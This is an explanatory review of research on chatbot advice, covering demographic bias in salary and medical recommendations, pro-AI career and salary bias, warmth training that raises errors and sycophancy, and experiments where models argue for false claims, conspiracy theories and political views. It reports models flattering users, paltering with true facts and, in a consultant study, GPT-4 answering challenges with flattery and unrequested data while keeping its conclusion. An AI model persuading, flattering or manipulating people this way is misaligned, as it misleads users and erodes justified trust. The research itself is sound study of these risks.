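A woman who asks a chatbot for negotiation advice sees only the answer to her own request. Bringing up parental leave is sensible advice for many people, and she can't tell from the answer that a man with the same job offer would have read more about equity. An employer that offers women worse terms usually has records that would show the difference, but a candidate has no record of the advice other people received.

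A woman would not learn much about bias by comparing her chatbot's advice with one man's, because a model's recommendations vary for other reasons too. The salary gaps in the second study ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations, depending on the model. If the recommendations follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man's target would be higher than a randomly chosen woman's about 54% of the time for the smallest gap and 65% for the largest. She would have to send the same request many times under male and female names to detect the bias.

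### Clues in earlier messages

People who leave out their names may still get different advice, because their vocabulary, grammar and choice of subjects can hint at who they are. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested for this with 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics were on record. They followed each conversation with a new question, worded the same for everyone, such as whether to see a doctor about a two-day headache. Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 then answered yes or no, or named a salary.

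The answers differed by group in all five areas that the researchers tested:

- **Salary:** Both models recommended lower starting salaries to non-White users than to White users. Llama 3 recommended higher ones to women than to men. The largest average gap was just over $400.
- **Medical help:** Both models were more likely to advise most non-White groups to seek care than White users, and less likely to advise older people to do so than younger ones with the same symptoms.
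- **Legal rights:** Llama 3 gave women and non-binary people answers in their favour more often than it gave them to men. Qwen3 did the same for Black users compared with White users.
- **Government benefits:** Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified, although gender had no bearing on eligibility.
- **Political facts:** Both models gave more liberal answers to women than to men, and more conservative ones to Black users than to White users.

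For some groups and subjects, the answers differed significantly on more than half of the questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance. However, Kearney and colleagues picked the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, so the rate would probably be lower for ordinary questions. The average shifts across all questions were also small.

The paper's title attributes the differences to the way people talk, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of style, because the earlier conversations also contained topics and opinions, and some users may have stated their identity outright. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, so the results show little about how the models respond to African American English. The evidence on dialect that Kearney and colleagues cite is mixed. One study found that models gave harsher sentences to defendants whose tweets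 were in African American English, while another found that dialect had no significant effect on which universities or places to live a model recommended.

A study described by MIT News comes closer to isolating the effect of writing style. The researchers made changes to patients' messages that had no clinical meaning but mimicked how people really write. These changes were more likely to alter the recommendations for female patients, and a higher percentage of women were advised not to seek care when human doctors thought they should.

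Llama 3's salary figures were higher for women, the reverse of what Born and colleagues found with Llama 3.3. The studies used different model versions and different questions, but the way each signalled gender may also matter. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed the answers in only partly overlapping ways. An audit that relies on names may therefore miss a bias that appears with another cue, or find one in the opposite direction.

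### Medical recommendations by patient group

In their audit, Young and Matthews looked for bias in the treatment of pain. Doctors in the United States undertreat pain in patients from racial and ethnic minorities, and a model trained on medical writing could have learned the same bias. In an earlier test, the older models GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and gender.

The new audit covered 17 models in a total of 24 configurations. Each configuration took the role of a physician and assessed six emergency cases, and most also assessed 50 cases written by a clinician. The patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. Some versions of the cases stated this, and others gave only a name, with pronouns where needed.

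Young and Matthews compared each of the other patients with the White man in the same case, making 1,386 comparisons. With no bias at all, about 69 of these would look significant at the usual 5% threshold. No difference remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The pain ratings were close enough to rule out a gap of more than one point on a ten-point scale. The estimates for opioid decisions were less precise, and in the first part of the audit they could not rule out a gap of about 20 percentage points.

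The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race or sex did. The White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

The audit also measured how often a model changed its answer when the request stayed the same. Earlier research that Young and Matthews cite found that one clinical AI system changed its answer in 17.9% of repeated pairs when deciding whether to be cautious with controlled substances. When auditors ask each question only once for a Black patient and once for a White patient, this instability can look like bias.

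These results don't rule out bias in other medical decisions. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* reports 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays, in which three commercial models changed some recommendations when the researchers added a patient's race or sex. The differences were statistically robust but tiny. On outcomes graded in ordered categories, the largest was less than 6% of one category's width.

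Other labels produced much larger effects. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases, presenting each case once without a label and once with each of 32 patient labels. The clinical details of each case stayed the same, so any difference in the recommendations came from the label alone. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended a mental-health assessment in every case. The older GPT-4o had done so in roughly 41 to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

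Bias can also affect how easy advice is to follow. In *Dr. Bias*, Kondrup and Imouza (2025) simulated patients of different sexes, ages and ethnicities asking medical questions. They found that Indigenous and intersex patients received less readable and more complex answers. An audit that recorded only the recommended treatment would miss this difference.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* may be the most relevant study for someone consulting a chatbot about their own symptoms. It tested OpenAI's consumer health tool. Across 960 responses, the patient's race and gender had no significant effect on how urgently the tool told them to seek care, although the test was not precise enough to rule out meaningful differences. The tool also recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, an error that could harm patients of any group.

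### Career and investment advice that favours AI

Comparing answers to different users can't reveal a bias that affects everyone's advice in the same way. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for such a bias by asking 11 models for their top five investments, fields of study, careers and startup ideas. AI appeared in 75% of all the lists, usually in first place. It appeared in 61% of the career lists and 41% of the investment lists.

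Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence rather than bias because nobody knows how often AI should appear in such lists. The questions also asked for the best or most promising options at the moment, and other research cited in their paper found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

Salary estimates can be tested more strictly because they can be compared with records. The researchers took 2,004 jobs from US Department of Labor files and matched AI jobs with others of the same occupation, industry, state and wage level. On average, the models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and by 3.5% for the others.

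In a further test, Trabelsi and colleagues swapped the titles within 495 matched pairs of AI and non-AI jobs and changed nothing else. An AI title raised the estimated salary by about 10.2%, while the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more. All 11 models overestimated pay by more for AI jobs than for the matched non-AI jobs.

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that the cause may be enthusiastic writing about AI in the training data, or human raters' preference for answers that sound ambitious. They tested neither explanation, and they did not study whether users act on the advice. A user who followed it might choose a degree or turn down another job in expectation of a salary that AI work doesn't pay.

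## Human-like manner and belief in false health advice

Bad advice does little harm if nobody believes it, and people judge advice partly by how it sounds. Researchers have tested how much this matters by giving people the same false statements in different styles. They chose the statements themselves, so these experiments measure belief in bad advice, not the bias of any real model. Another team trained existing models to sound friendlier and counted their mistakes.

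### How a model comes to sound like a doctor or a friend

When doctors write, they name a likely cause, give figures, use words such as "typically" and tell the patient when to seek help. Friends sympathise first and tend to say "we". A model learns both styles in pretraining, because a sentence in clinical language is usually followed by more clinical language. Post-training then makes one style the default, usually that of a polite and well-informed assistant.

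A model can emulate either style whether or not the content is sound. Both of these statements are false, because antibiotics don't act on the viruses that cause colds:

- "Antibiotics typically shorten the course of a common cold by two to three days."
- "Colds are miserable, you poor thing! Ask for antibiotics and you'll be back on your feet by Friday."

The first could come from a clinic's leaflet and the second from a friend, and neither style depends on the claim being true. Nearly every page of medical writing in the training text shows how doctors phrase things, but few pages deal with antibiotics and colds, and some of those are wrong.

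CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes an audit of five chatbots. The auditors point out that chatbots draw partly on question-and-answer forums and social media, which makes their answers more fluent but may make them less accurate.

A chatbot's persona is the character it presents to users. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds propose thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, which avoids assuming that it believes its own answers. The model continues the conversation with something the character would plausibly say. A helpful medical adviser would plausibly give a clear answer, so a clear answer fits the character even when it is wrong.

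They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot can play without choosing an object, by giving answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to produce its final answer again, it may name a different object that fits just as well. In the same way, a chatbot can play a doctor who has a diagnosis in mind without having settled on one.

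### Why the usual signs of competence mislead

In people, a competent manner is some evidence of competence. Someone who talks fluently about drug doses has probably studied them. Confidence carries a risk for doctors, who may lose patients if they are often sure and wrong. Advice that fits a person's circumstances usually means that the adviser listened. A chatbot can easily produce the same signs. It writes fluently on almost any subject, faces no penalty for a confident mistake and can tailor an answer by reusing details from the user's message, as ELIZA did with keywords in the 1960s.

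How far a sign such as confidence should change a reader's mind depends on how much more often it comes with right answers than with wrong ones:

New odds that the answer is right = old odds × (share of right answers with the sign ÷ share of wrong answers with the sign)

Suppose a human adviser sounds confident in 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. A listener who starts out 50% sure of an answer should become 67% sure, or odds of 2 to 1, when the adviser sounds confident. If a chatbot sounds confident in 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones, its confidence should not change the listener's estimate. A listener who treats the chatbot like the human adviser will be 67% sure of an answer that has a 50% chance of being right.

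People respond socially to computers even when they know they are using a machine. *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026) describes experiments by Nass, Steuer and Tauber in which experienced computer users were polite to machines. They rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, much as people are kinder about someone's work to their face. On this account, a friendly chatbot can trigger habits that people learned with each other without making anyone think it is human.

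### False health claims from a chatty assistant

In *Chat but Verify*, a preregistered study, Liao and Sundar (2026) tested whether a conversational manner makes people trust false information. They divided 477 adults among eight versions of a health assistant. Each version paired one of two levels of conversational style with one of four arrangements for checking facts.

*Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Век, describes the set-up. The researchers told participants that they were testing a new assistant, Aida, based on ChatGPT technology, but in fact everyone received the same prepared dialogue. The more conversational version of Aida added greetings and small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat and displayed its answers letter by letter, as if typing. The plainer version had none of these features.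 Each false claim stayed on the screen for about eight seconds.

Participants found the false information more credible when it came from the more conversational version. Some of it was absurd, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, an example Liao gives in McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Both versions made the same claims, which suggests that the conversational manner made them more credible. The experiment can't show which of the small talk, the memory and the typing effect mattered, because the conversational version combined all three.

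Liao and Sundar explain the result by what they call the negative machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and can't detect emotions. The conversational style weakened this assumption, and that shift was associated with greater trust in Aida. There is also a positive machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are accurate and objective, but the conversational style did not make people think Aida was any more accurate or objective.

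If this is right, the chatty manner only removed a reason for doubt, and that reason had little to do with the claims themselves. Judging whether ginger works better than chemotherapy doesn't take intuition or sympathy, so a machine's apparent warmth is no evidence either way.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The researchers controlled how conversational Aida was but could not control what people assumed about machines, and someone who trusts an assistant for another reason may also rate it as less mechanical. In an earlier conference abstract about an experiment with the same design and number of participants, Liao and Sundar credited a different shortcut, social presence, the feeling of being with someone. Both shortcuts may contribute to the effect.

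The experiment also varied whether and how people could check Aida's claims. One group couldn't check them, another had to click a button to check them before going on, and a third could click the button or skip it. The fourth group got only a cue, which McVerry describes as a small warning icon and Век as a button that didn't work. The cue barely changed trust. People who checked the claims found the information much less credible, but only 61 of the 122 people who had a choice checked.

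People who choose to check may be more doubtful to begin with, so the group that had to check gives a fairer test of the tool. But even that group never checked a true claim, so a tool that made people distrust everything would also have looked effective. Participants rated credibility after a single scripted exchange, and none had to decide anything about their own health.

### Training models to sound warmer

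Liao and Sundar changed the manner and kept the content the same, but a developer who changes a real chatbot's manner may also change its content. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested this on five models, from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

Their hypothesis starts from the training text. People who want to seem warm often soften hard truths, tell white lies and avoid contradicting each other. If warm wording and agreement occur together in human writing, a model that learns to use more warm wording may also agree more. Any resulting errors would then be partly a bias inherited from how people write.

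The researchers collected 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve its meaning and factual accuracy. They fine-tuned the five models on the rewritten answers. Human raters confirmed that the new versions sounded warmer. The team then asked the original and warm versions questions with known answers:

| Type of question | Rise in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
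|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for differences between models and tests. That is less than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract, but the original models had error rates of only 4% to 35%, and the relative increase averaged about 60%.

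The gap between the warm and original versions widened to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and to 11 points when they stated a mistaken belief. It narrowed to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration for the model, which is hard to explain if warm models simply give answers that please the user.

The team's online summary of *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models identify the idea as a hoax, but a warmer model might call coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack and continue its answer on that basis.

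Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but after adjusting for length, their error rate was still 7.0 points higher than the originals'. Telling a model to be warm, without further training, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

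These checks make warmth the likely cause, although the warm and cold answers may have differed in other ways. They don't show where the link between warmth and error comes from. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that one source is human conversation and another is human ratings, because raters may reward warmth over correctness. All five models had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't separate these two sources.

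How often this happens outside the laboratory is also uncertain. Perhaps few people send messages that combine sadness, a mistaken belief and a factual question. But the team trained its models on ordinary conversations, and a company building a companion chatbot might use far more emotional ones.

### Warmth and the decision to check an answer

A friendly chatbot's errors matter less if people check its answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with answers from either a warm or a neutral chatbot. Three of the six answers each person saw, chosen at random, were wrong. The questions were obscure. One asked which non-primate animals first showed that they recognised themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot sometimes answered Asian elephants.

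Participants could search the web or ask another chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited, so the researchers did not have to rely on participants' memory of what they had checked.

When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. People saw a randomly chosen style, and the wrong answers were also chosen at random, so this is good evidence that warmth increased overreliance. Agreement rates can't show whether people were aware of the influence, which Yazan and colleagues describe as subconscious.

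Whether people checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as their trust in chatbots. Some checked regardless of the question because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot, while others never felt a need to check. Both habits are poorly calibrated because they don't depend on how likely a particular answer is to be wrong.

Participants who checked answers with another AI source tended to be more accurate, but using a traditional web search did not predict accuracy. Participants chose their own sources, so the difference may be due to the people rather than the sources. They also earned only £0.10 for each question, which gave them little reason to spend several minutes on one, whereas someone with a worrying symptom has more at stake.

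Earlier studies of warmth have had mixed results. Yazan and colleagues cite a study by Takayanagi and colleagues in which users trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. They also cite a study by Xiao and colleagues in which warmth did not make people more willing to accept chatbots.

Oleksa tested whether a chatbot's style affects how far people move toward its advice, a measure called the weight of advice. In this experiment, 108 people judged four moral dilemmas, received advice and could discuss it with a chatbot before revising their judgments. One chatbot expressed care, another treated the dilemma as a problem it shared with the user, and a third was neutral. The style made no significant difference to the weight of advice.

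However, the participants noticed little difference between the three chatbots, so the result is weak evidence that warmth has no effect. Among people who began with little confidence in their own judgment, the caring chatbot had significantly more influence than the neutral one. Oleksa found this in an exploratory analysis, where chance results are more likely, and treats it as a hypothesis for others to test.

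### Accuracy and tone in medical advice

*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) provides the main evidence against a large effect of tone. The researchers showed 115 people 15 short chatbot exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches with visual disturbance, heartburn and a child's high fever. They judged the advice accurate in ten exchanges and inaccurate in five. Some answers sounded confident and others tentative. About half carried a disclaimer, and the disclaimers had mixed effects.

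Accuracy was the strongest predictor of trust. People rated inaccurate advice roughly two points lower than accurate advice on a seven-point scale. Overall, they agreed that the advice was accurate in 75% of ratings of accurate answers and 23% of ratings of inaccurate ones. More people accepted inaccurate advice about chest pain (27%) and headaches with visual disturbance (36%), which can be serious, than about heartburn (11%).

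Tone had little influence, and participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative. Tone may not matter much, or it may matter but have barely differed between these answers, because "this may be" sounded nearly as sure to participants as "this is". If the second explanation is right, a developer who adds cautious phrases to a chatbot's answers can't assume that users will notice the caution.

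The study's design doesn't show which of these readings is right. An AI tool wrote the exchanges, and Denecke and Gabarron did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, so a tentative answer about a rash differed from a confident one in more than tone. All participants also saw the exchanges in the same order and reported what they would do in a hypothetical case. And people could ignore a confident tone but still respond to small talk or sympathy.

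### Manner apart from content

Experiments by Liao and Sundar and by Yazan and colleagues support the view that manner can make people believe false statements. Both kept the false content the same and changed the style, and belief or agreement was higher with the friendlier style. Neither shows that manner matters more than content. Denecke and Gabarron's participants mostly told good advice from bad, and fewer of them believed the wrong advice about heartburn, a common complaint, than the wrong advice about headaches with visual disturbance.

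Manner may therefore matter most when people can't judge the content. Yazan and colleagues used obscure questions, and Oleksa found a sign of an effect only among people who were unsure. The ginger claim fits this pattern less well. Most adults have some reason to doubt that ginger outperforms chemotherapy, yet the conversational style still made Aida's false claims more credible.

In a real chatbot, a warmer manner could add errors and make each error more convincing. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 20 of 100 questions and its users believe 40% of the wrong answers, which gives them 8 false beliefs. If warmth training raises the errors to 27 and the friendlier wording leads users to believe 50% of them, the number of false beliefs rises to 13.5. The extra errors alone would have raised it to 10.8, and the friendlier wording alone to 10. These figures are invented, except that the rise in errors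 is close to the one Ibrahim and colleagues measured. An experiment on the combined effect would have to let people consult the original and warm versions of the same model and record what they believed afterwards.

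## Chatbots instructed to argue for false claims

Aida, the health assistant in Liao and Sundar's experiment, could only repeat a script, whereas a real chatbot can answer a user's objection with more evidence or a different line of reasoning. If true claims are easier to argue for than false ones, a chatbot that can argue would convince fewer people of its mistakes than of its correct answers.

Several teams have tested this by telling models which side to take. The bias in these experiments comes from the researchers' instructions, not from training data, so the results apply only to the later steps, when people believe misleading advice and perhaps act on it.

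### A quiz with money at stake

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. Every question had two possible answers and was about trivia, a common illusion or a future event. Some people took the quiz alone. The rest chatted about each question with either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The software randomly assigned this partner to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. Human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. The quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

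The table gives the share of questions that people answered correctly:

| Partner | Partner argued for the right answer | Partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone scored 70.2%. Claude raised that score by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. The paid human partners changed it by 7.8 points in each direction.

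Claude's wrong advice lowered accuracy by more percentage points than its right advice raised it. But people who score 70.2% alone can gain at most 29.8 points and can lose up to 70.2. Claude's advice produced 41% of the possible gain and 22% of the possible loss, which suggests that right answers were easier to argue for. Claude still wasn't useful overall, because it argued for right and wrong answers about equally often, and the help and the harm roughly cancelled out.

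Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and replaced the forecasting questions with ones about finance and conspiracy theories. Accuracy was 75.3% for people working alone. DeepSeek raised it by 8.3 points when arguing for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 points when arguing for wrong ones. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first study, using only the types of question that both studies included. DeepSeek did significantly better than the humans only when it argued for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the researchers did not randomly assign people to DeepSeek or a human persuader.

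Many quiz takers resisted the bad advice. They chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it, while people working alone got about 30% of the questions wrong. Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank as the quiz went on.

### Conspiracy theories argued both ways

People may give up beliefs about politics and power less easily than trivia answers, which few care much about. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,724 Americans for three experiments. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who started between 25 and 75, which excluded firm believers and sceptics. Participants then chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue for or against the theory.

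In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.7 points on average when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. A model with its normal safeguards gave similar results.

One participant was at first 49% sure that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. After the model wrote about supposed classified documents and independent laboratory tests, the participant was 99% sure. Changes this large were unusual. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory, compared with 8% of those who heard arguments for it. Arguments for the truth may therefore be somewhat more likely to cause large changes in belief, even though the average change was about equal in the two groups.

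The misleading conversations also increased trust in AI more. Participants' agreement with the statement "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT" rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after the model argued for a conspiracy theory and by 0.37 points after it argued against one. Participants also thought the arguments for a theory were stronger and contained more new information, and they found the model less adversarial when it made them. Costello and colleagues suggest that this last difference may have arisen because participants had chosen theories they half believed, so a model that argued for the theory was agreeing with them. Well-calibrated trust would have fallen after the misleading conversations, since they contained more false claims.

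Participants who had heard arguments for a theory then learned that the AI had misled them, and a second chatbot immediately corrected the false claims one by one. Their belief in the theory ended about 6 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but people who get bad advice from an ordinary chatbot usually receive neither a warning that it was false nor an immediate correction.

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against a theory worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.2 points, but arguing for one now raised belief by only 4.8 points. Part of the reason is that the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In many of these, it began by supporting the theory, then presented accurate facts and ended by arguing against it.

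The instruction did not remove the effect completely, because true statements can also mislead. Using them to mislead is called paltering. For example, a chatbot might argue that a government is hiding one crime by accurately listing other crimes that governments have hidden. In all three experiments, most claims in favour of conspiracy theories were accurate. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, belief rose by 8 to 13 points, depending on the experiment.

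### Why more claims bring more false ones

The best-supported explanation for why chatbots persuade is that they supply a lot of information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), in which 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The models argued for opinions, which are not true or false in themselves, but supported them with factual claims that the researchers could check.

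Each model received one of eight instructions on how to persuade. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for telling it simply to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than either.

Hackenburg and colleagues define information density as the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with an additional shift of about 0.3 points, but the instructions may also have changed the conversations in other ways. Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts more directly in a related experiment on voters. When they stopped chatbots from using facts and evidence, the chatbots lost more than half of their persuasive power, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding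 voters*.

Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. With the instruction to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. The number of inaccurate claims is:

Inaccurate claims = total claims × (1 − share that are accurate)

If the more informative chatbot makes 25 claims per conversation and the other makes 10, the number of inaccurate claims rises from 10 × 0.22 = 2.2 to 25 × 0.38 = 9.5, and the number of accurate ones from 7.8 to 15.5. Users of the more informative chatbot therefore read about twice as many true claims and more than four times as many false ones.

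David Rand, who worked on both studies, explains in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of good ones and starts using worse ones.

On this account, the false claims are a by-product and do not make the model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model to make up information. It became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to settle the matter. Across all their conditions, making more inaccurate claims was not associated with greater persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims.

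### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

If volume is what persuades, a chatbot should beat even skilled people, because nobody can write as fast. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that pointed this way. In it, 4,955 Americans were shown short political messages by GPT-4 or by professional political consultants, and GPT-4's messages were at least as persuasive overall. Telling GPT-4 to write like a supporter of the reader's own party made no significant difference on average. This is weak evidence that such imitation doesn't help, since readers correctly identified the intended party only 46% of the time.

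Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set newer models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against much stronger opposition in live conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The shifts in opinion below are relative to people who chatted about a neutral topic:

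| Persuader | Average shift toward the assigned view (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement in persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

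The models lost their advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited them to human length and speed. Elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the unrestricted models wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limits cut the models' claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. They also changed speed and length, so the effect of the number of claims can't be separated from the other two. But across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

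Liu and colleagues had suggested a different cause, confident wording. In their quiz, Claude used words such as "completely" and "definitely" more often than the human persuaders did, and this statistically explained part of its advantage. In the 2026 experiments, the models used fewer such words than people and still persuaded more, so confident wording is probably not the main reason.

Tom Stafford, a psychologist quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, sees good news in these results. He argues that people who change their minds when they get more facts are behaving reasonably, and that the evidence limits what anyone can persuade them of. In practice, though, the limit is what sounds plausible to someone who doesn't check. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate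 had almost no relationship with people's feeling that the persuader had "lied or made things up" (correlation 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims also went with about the same amount of persuasion.

Stafford's other point, which is harder to answer, is that few people in daily life give an opposing view 14 minutes of sincere attention, the median length of the conversations.

In a final experiment, the AI also changed how much people donated. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. In Maier and colleagues' malaria charity experiment, people rated ChatGPT as far more convincing than human advisers but did not give significantly more. The two experiments differed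 in many ways, one of which was that Claude had explicit instructions to raise money and a strategy for doing so.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. But much advice leads to a single decision soon afterwards, such as whether to accept a job offer, and a belief that fades within months can still affect that decision.

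### Consultants who challenged the answer

A chatbot can also use persuasive tactics when nobody has asked it to. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the model's replies. They wanted to see what happened when the consultants questioned the model to check its work.

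GPT-4 defended its answer harder the more the consultants challenged it. It first added statistics supporting its original conclusion. If a consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to try harder, but kept the same conclusion. After further challenges it used a wider range of tactics, including claims about its own credibility and attempts to build rapport. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* reports that the model gave users large amounts of data and analysis they hadn't requested. This resembles the dense information that made chatbots persuasive in the political experiments, although here the users were trying to find mistakes.

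GPT-4 flattered the consultants but kept its answer, whereas sycophancy is usually described as a model giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees. A user who sees an apology and a page of new figures may think the model has reconsidered its answer when it has only argued further for it. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat, where the model can't respond with more arguments.

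Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. The second objection matters more. A good adviser should defend a sound recommendation, so resisting a challenge is a fault only if the recommendation was wrong or the new evidence was poor. The study shows how one older model responded when questioned, but it does not show that chatbots generally defend errors more strongly than correct answers.

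### From instructed persuasion to ordinary bias

Apart from GPT-4 in the consultant study, the models in these experiments were instructed to change people's minds. A chatbot that suggests a lower salary to a woman than to a man ordinarily has no such instruction, and it doesn't spend 14 minutes defending the figure or look for the argument most likely to convince her. The size of these effects is therefore a poor guide to how many people would follow inherited bias. It could even be an underestimate in some cases, since Liu and colleagues warned their quiz takers that the advice might not help, and people who ask a chatbot for advice usually expect that it will.

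The difficulty of spotting false claims is more likely to carry over to ordinary chatbot answers, because it depends on what readers know and not on why the model made the claim. These answers also contain many factual claims, too many for a user to check easily. A model's accuracy can also change without special training in persuasion. In the study of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that were about the same size but differed in OpenAI's post-training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

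A model instructed to support a conspiracy theory can mislead people by selecting true facts that favour it, and a model that has learned from one-sided writing could make a similar selection without any instruction. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which chatbots' summaries of historical events shifted readers' opinions, although the summaries were accurate and answered neutral questions. The researchers attribute this to slants in how the models framed events. AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* explains that such slants can come from ideological leanings in the training data.

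Telling GPT-4o to be truthful reduced belief in conspiracy theories because the model could often avoid false claims. The same instruction may help less against bias inherited from training data. If a model has learned a misconception from that data, the instruction gives it no way to recognise the error, and the model may repeat it as fact.

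## Experiments in which the advice is usually or always wrong

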